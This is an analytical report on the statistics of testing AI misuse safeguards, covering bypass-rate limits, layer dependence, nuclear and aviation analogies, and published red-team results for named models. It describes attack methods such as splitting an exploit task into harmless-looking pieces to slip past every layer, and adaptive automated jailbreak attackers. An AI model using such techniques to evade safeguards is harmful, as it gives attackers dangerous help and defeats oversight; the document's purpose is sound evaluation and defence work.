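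Instead of independence, extrapolation assumes that the prompts in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution, and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt, and that a fit to only ten values depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test. In a safeguard stack, a prompt that the input classifier always blocks also has a bypass probability of exactly zero, however close it came to the classifier's threshold. A strong classifier may therefore leave fewer than ten prompts with a measurable probability.

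Later work has tried to improve both the measurements and the model. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that forecasts of its most serious failures become more accurate. The training uses a risk score's contribution only when that would lower the risk on that task. Without this restriction, training could improve the forecasts by making failures more common.

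### Evidence from before the test

A developer may have reasons besides attack tests to trust a safeguard, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with a test that found no failures, while assuming as little as possible about everything else. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that it explains how aviation regulators can approve software that no test could show to be safe enough.

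Let P₀ be the probability that a system has no dangerous faults at all, and q its failure rate if it does have some. Then

probability of n uses without failure = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If there is a 90% chance that the system is fault-free, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however long people use it. A clean test of r attempts then changes the odds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of stopping the next m attempts is

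[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(r + m)] ÷ [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^r]

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes this probability lowest. A very high q would probably have caused a failure in the test, and a very low q would rarely cause one later, so the worst value lies in between. With P₀ at 50% and 10,000 clean attempts, the worst q for the next 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 11,000.

For a developer who expects 10,000 serious attempts a year, the chance of a year without a bypass is:

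| Clean test attempts | Uniform prior | P₀ = 50% | P₀ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 92% | 99% |

A developer who can defend a P₀ of 90% gets more assurance from 1,000 attempts than one using the uniform prior gets from 30,000. But the 1,000 attempts add only three percentage points, and the rest of the assurance comes from P₀, so the safety claim depends mostly on the argument for P₀. To estimate P₀, Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a certain kind of fault, or checking how many systems already in use have never had such a failure.

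For a stack made only of trained models, P₀ is practically zero, because some prompt will almost certainly get past all of them. The method then gives no useful assurance. If P₀ is exactly zero, the method's worst-case prediction is zero no matter how many attempts the stack has stopped.

Rushby and colleagues found that for P₀ above 90%, the prediction stays well above P₀ if the clean record covers more than a tenth of the total period. Airliners cannot meet this condition at first, because flight tests before approval might number only a thousand, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. Regulators can instead ask for confidence in just the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If that period is clean, it supports confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet.

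AI developers could also release a system to a few users and expand access as it accumulates use without a known bypass. However, a bypass that gets past every layer may go undetected, unlike an aircraft failure, which airlines notice. Attackers may also ignore a system until it is widely available, so the early record may be of little help in predicting later attacks.

### A safeguard that might be perfect

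Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies the same idea to a single layer. The bound is p × q, where p is a complex layer's bypass rate and q is the probability that a simpler layer is imperfect. The developer has to argue only that the simpler layer may be free of faults, not the whole stack.

Littlewood and Rushby require that a layer's perfection be a fact about the layer itself, not about the evidence for it. Having a valid proof of correctness does not make a layer perfect, because the proof might rest on a mistaken description of what the layer should do. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, adds that the tools used for a proof can contain faults. A single failure in testing rules out the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel, because they can't repair it and keep the claim.

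The table applies these conditions to common AI safeguards:

| Safeguard | Could it be perfect? |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier, model judge or refusals | No, because testers keep finding attempts that get past them |
| Rules that match harmful text | No, because the same action can take many forms |
| Fixed list of allowed actions | Possibly, if every action on it is harmless whatever the details |
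| No password or permission for the harmful action | Possibly, if the agent has no other way to carry it out or obtain access |
| No network connection | Possibly, for harms that require contact with the outside |

All the plausible candidates for the perfect layer prevent actions. When the information itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, a safeguard has to judge what a text means. No simple mechanism can do that without error, so a chatbot that answers open questions has no obvious candidate.

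Suppose an agent's model judge blocks all 299 harmful actions in a test, which is enough to show at 95% confidence that it lets through at most 1% of them. Reviewers then inspect the agent's permissions and estimate the chance of a gap at 1 in 200. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate of 1 in 10,000. But if attackers learn to fool the judge every time, the bound rises to 1 in 200, because only the permissions still protect against harmful actions.

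Littlewood and Rushby also add a term C for faults that could defeat both channels, so the full bound is approximately C + p × q. In an AI stack, one settings file might control both the judge and the permissions, or the developer might have misunderstood which actions are harmful. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, following the limits that British assessors place on such claims. This raises the bound in the example from 5 to 6 in 100,000. With this value of C, the argument can't support a target below 1 in 100,000, however good the two layers are.

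*Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) relaxes the requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect", meaning a failure rate so small that it makes no practical difference. If the permissions might fail once in a million attempts even without a gap, the bound in the example rises only from 6 to 6.1 in 100,000. This does not help with a classifier that lets through 1 attempt in 1,000, because adding that rate to the bound would bring it to more than ten times the target.

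## What published safeguard tests support

To calculate an upper limit on a bypass rate, a reader needs the number of trials and bypasses. Kaur looked for both in nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one measured outcome came with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the disclosures reported the dependence between trials, such as how often variants of one prompt succeed together. Kaur describes the review as preliminary, and it did not look at dependence between layers.

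A result can be imprecise even when its exact counts are published. The Claude 2 model card, one of the nine documents, lists 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from those counts. Without them, nobody outside the company could have calculated the interval.

### Outside attacks on Claude Fable 5.1

Newer documents give more detail. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how three outside organisations attacked the model's cybersecurity safeguards. One of them, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker trained on many strategies, including techniques people had used in Gray Swan's public attack competitions. The automated attacker tried to get information from the model on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which could serve attackers or defenders. It also tried to get working exploits for 24 code files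 with known vulnerabilities.

| Gray Swan's test | Successes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Dual-use queries | 2 of 100 | 6.2% |
| Working exploits | 0 of 24 | 11.7% |

The limits come from applying the one-sided binomial formula to Anthropic's counts and are not Anthropic's own figures. The calculation assumes that the queries are independent and resemble what real attackers would ask. Each query or code file counts as one trial, no matter how many messages the attacker sends about it.

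These limits come from end-to-end tests, but they are weak. Even the lowest, 3.0%, is about 300 times a target rate of 1 in 10,000.

The other two organisations made many more requests. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. How much this proves depends on the trial unit:

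| What counts as one trial for Trajectory Labs | Trials | 95% upper limit if all failed |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 6,500 | 1 in 2,200 |
| One hour of work | 74 | 4% |
| One ten-hour campaign | 7 | 35% |

The first row is far too optimistic because people who attack a model for 74 hours base each request on the replies to earlier ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many separate campaigns the testers ran, so a reader can't tell which of the other two rows applies. The same problem affects 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts, which would support a limit of about 1 in 2,200 if they were all independent.

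### Harmful tasks in permitted pieces

Whether all of Trajectory Labs' attempts failed depends on the definition of failure. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one involved finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers obtained one with help from a less capable model.

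Anthropic does not count these four against Fable 5.1 because the second model supplied the critical steps and Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. This is a reasonable argument about how much Fable 5.1 adds to an attacker's abilities, but it rests on an expectation. A control run in which the same testers used only weaker models would test that expectation. If a bypass means any exploit the testers obtained with Fable 5.1's help, there were four bypasses and the limits in the table don't apply.

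Splitting a task also exposes a dependence between layers that single-layer tests would miss. Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall aim in these sessions, and its safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Each piece passed because the policy permits it. An input classifier, the model's refusals and an output classifier would all let such a piece through for the same reason, and another layer that judges one request at a time wouldn't help. Layer tests that use openly harmful requests would give low bypass rates for all three, and multiplying those rates would give an even lower figure.

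### An attacker with 400 calls

Anthropic also runs an internal test in which the attacker is a language model without safety training. The attacker can call the safeguarded model up to 400 times. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. An automated check decides whether the attacker reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files in a simulated victim's directory. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

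This design counts a whole search as one attempt, which suits tests against attackers who adapt, but each trial takes more resources. Anthropic standardised on eight runs per model. If eight independent runs at one task all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attacker's chance of success at that task would be 31%.

An attacker's failure to get past safeguards is stronger evidence that they work if the same attacker usually succeeds with them off. Kaur calls this comparison a positive control, and writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the attacker's success rate against them. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 is an exception. The jailbreak succeeded on 83% of the cybersecurity tasks with blocking off, so an ineffective attack can't explain the later 0% success rate with blocking on.

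There is indirect evidence of this kind for Fable 5.1. With safeguards off, the underlying model wrote full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known Firefox flaws, so it has the skill that the outside testers were trying to elicit. Anthropic did not report the capability tests for the safeguarded version, because its classifiers "consistently fire" on them and pass the work to Claude Opus 4.8. The exploit requests in capability tests are undisguised, so this shows that the classifiers recognise open requests but is little evidence of how they handle disguised ones.

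### No universal jailbreak

Developers often report that testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many forbidden requests. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic ran an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours before the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, and nobody found one. If the bounty consisted of 25 independent 40-hour campaigns, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that such a campaign finds a universal jailbreak would be 11%. If it consisted of 100 independent ten-hour campaigns, the limit would be 3%, but it would apply to ten hours of searching instead of 40.

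Neither figure puts an upper limit on the bypass rate, because testers could find dozens of one-off bypasses and still have no universal technique to report. CyberScoop noted at the launch that Anthropic had not specified whether the tests had found partial jailbreaks. The distinction between partial and universal jailbreaks mattered within days, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's response that this was not a real jailbreak.

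Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks on four properties: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Its system cards for Fable 5.1 and, later in September, for Claude Opus 5.5 report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The grades help developers decide what to fix first because, unlike a count of bypasses, they distinguish trivial leaks from disasters. But they describe only techniques that people have found, so a developer can't use them to predict how many of next year's 10,000 serious attempts will succeed.

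Many other published statements only compare one system with another. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 are "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and red-teaming. Such a comparison gives a limit only if the older system already has one.

### Figures for single layers

OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 monitor are among the most informative because they include the miss rate of each stage and of the two together, so readers don't have to assume that the stages fail independently. If all the figures come from the same examples, dividing the combined miss rate by the prompt stage's miss rate gives the share of prompt-stage misses that the generation stage also missed. In biology, the generation stage missed 10.3% of all harmful examples but 42% of those the prompt stage had missed (5.2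 ÷ 12.3). In cybersecurity, it missed 20.2% of all harmful examples but 77% of those the prompt stage had missed.

Anthropic's chart of classifier coverage for Fable 5.1 shows that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, but the accompanying text doesn't give the number of examples, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. A classifier that blocked everything would also get a perfect score, so the number of harmless users it stops matters too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that less than 5% of sessions triggered the original safeguards. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

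The same system card reports how the model handles harmful requests without the production classifiers. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 99.53% of its answers were harmless and 0.47% were not. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Multiplying 0.47% by 1% gives about 1 in 21,000, but this calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.

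Neither Anthropic nor Poireault multiplies the 0.47% by the 1%, and it would be a mistake. Doing so would mean assuming that the layers fail independently and that the same attempts produced both rates. The 0.47% covers ordinary requests in 16 policy areas, from illegal drugs to violence. The 1% is the most that gets past a classifier when an attacker uses one particular technique to get cybersecurity help. An attacker using that technique may also get past the model's refusals far more than 0.47% of the time. The two figures also come from different versions of the model.

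Readers can sometimes estimate an unreported sample size from the margin of error. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.08 percentage points for the 0.47%. If that is a 95% margin and the prompts were independent, the test used about 28,000 prompts. In conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately 84% of the time (±6 points) without the system prompt and 100% of the time with it. The same calculation gives about 140 conversations for the 84% result. Anthropic gives no margin for the 100%, but if that test was the same size, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

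### Why developers measure layers separately

These problems concern what a reader can conclude about the whole stack. Developers also need to know which part of it to repair, and whole-stack results can hide the answer. Compare the share of harmful requests on which Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Model with claude.ai system prompt | 0.46% | 0.47% |

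The newer model's failure rate was 74% higher than the older model's without the system prompt, but seems to have been unchanged with it. This matters to companies that build on the model with their own instructions, and it helped Anthropic decide what to investigate. When Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, which also did better without the system prompt, it traced most of the difference to questions about illegal substances. Reviewers found that the model often refused the explicit request, then gave related practical details in the name of reducing harm. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use.

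The table also shows the risk of reusing one model's layer results for another. If the system prompt had removed the same proportion of failures from both models, the combined rate would have risen from 0.46% to 0.80%. It rose only to 0.47%, so the prompt could prevent most of the new failures, but that might not be true in another release.

Reusing per-layer results is still attractive, since developers release new models every few months and often keep the safeguards. Opus 5.5, for example, has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A classifier that reads only the user's prompt has the same solo bypass rate whichever model it protects. Other layers depend on the model. The first stage of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity monitor is a probe that reads the model's internal activations, which change with the model. Anthropic's biology classifiers also look for harmful outputs,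 which a new model may phrase differently. Even for the prompt classifier, only the solo rate carries over, so developers would still need to measure what share of its misses the new model refuses.

Secrecy is a further reason to limit what gets published, because a table showing which attacks each layer misses would help an attacker choose where to start. Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions. Secrecy justifies withholding prompts, thresholds and the weaknesses of particular layers, but a statement that an attacker succeeded on 2 of 200 queries reveals almost nothing. If anything, secrecy is a reason to publish whole-stack counts rather than layer results.

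### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies the overall conclusion. The first step largely determines which kind of test matters. If the requirement is that a certain kind of attacker can't get dangerous help from the deployed system, attacks on the whole system test that directly. To use results for one layer as support, the developer also needs an argument about the other layers.

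*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could make a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Red-teamers attack the safeguards and estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then estimates the remaining risk by modeling how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter. This approach tests the whole system and measures effort rather than a bypass rate. It avoids having to define a fixed mix of attacks, but the risk estimate depends on how well the red-teamers represent real attackers and how readily real attackers give up.

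The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The code sets no maximum bypass rate, so developers can't use it to work out how many attempts to run. It also doesn't specify whether to test the layers separately, together or both ways.

Kaur finds that the UK institute, the evaluation group METR and Anthropic's own safety policy all focus more on whether a model's good behaviour extends to new kinds of attack than on whether the tests are large enough or resemble real use. Kaur's proposed reporting template would fill much of this gap. For each kind of harm, the developer would publish the trial unit, both exact counts, the correlation between related trials, an upper limit that accounts for that correlation, and the attacker's success rate against a positive control.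 The developer would also set in advance the smallest difference the test should detect.

The developer already has the data for most of this. The success rate against an acceptable model and a measure of how closely the test resembles real attacks are harder to supply. The template also has no entry for individual layers. A developer who relied on an estimate made by multiplying the layers' rates would need to add each layer's rate, whether all the layers faced the same attempts, and how many attempts got past all of them.

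### How nuclear regulators credit a second system

Nuclear regulators have faced the same choice for decades, because many reactors have two different shutdown systems. British practice allows some multiplication but caps the benefit. If a main system and a backup have each passed the 4,603 simulated demands needed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two limits gives 1 in a million. Adding Littlewood and Rushby's allowance of 1 in 100,000 for faults that defeat both systems raises the combined claim to 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the product.

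Even the capped claim is generous for AI safeguards. Under that claim, the backup reduces failures about ninetyfold, whereas the second stage of OpenAI's biology monitor stopped only 58% of what the first had missed, a 2.4-fold reduction. A reactor's backup can also use entirely different and much simpler technology, and it doesn't have to withstand attackers. An allowance of 1 in 100,000 therefore has no basis for a stack of classifiers, and a developer would have to justify a much larger one from shared tests.

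The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took another approach in its 1993 policy on digital protection systems, which required applicants to assume that a common fault disabled the system during each accident they analysed. If the plant would then lose a necessary safety function, it had to have a different way to perform that function that the same fault was unlikely to affect. Since the Commission expanded the policy in 2023, applicants may instead show that such a fault would not significantly increase the plant's risk.

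AI developers could apply the 1993 rule by switching off one layer at a time and attacking the rest. In the three-layer example, the refusals and the output classifier would together let through 1 attempt in 500 if they failed independently. Supporting a limit of 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 attempts without a bypass, compared with 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. This weaker limit would still hold for the kinds of attacks tested even if attackers learned to defeat the input classifier every time.
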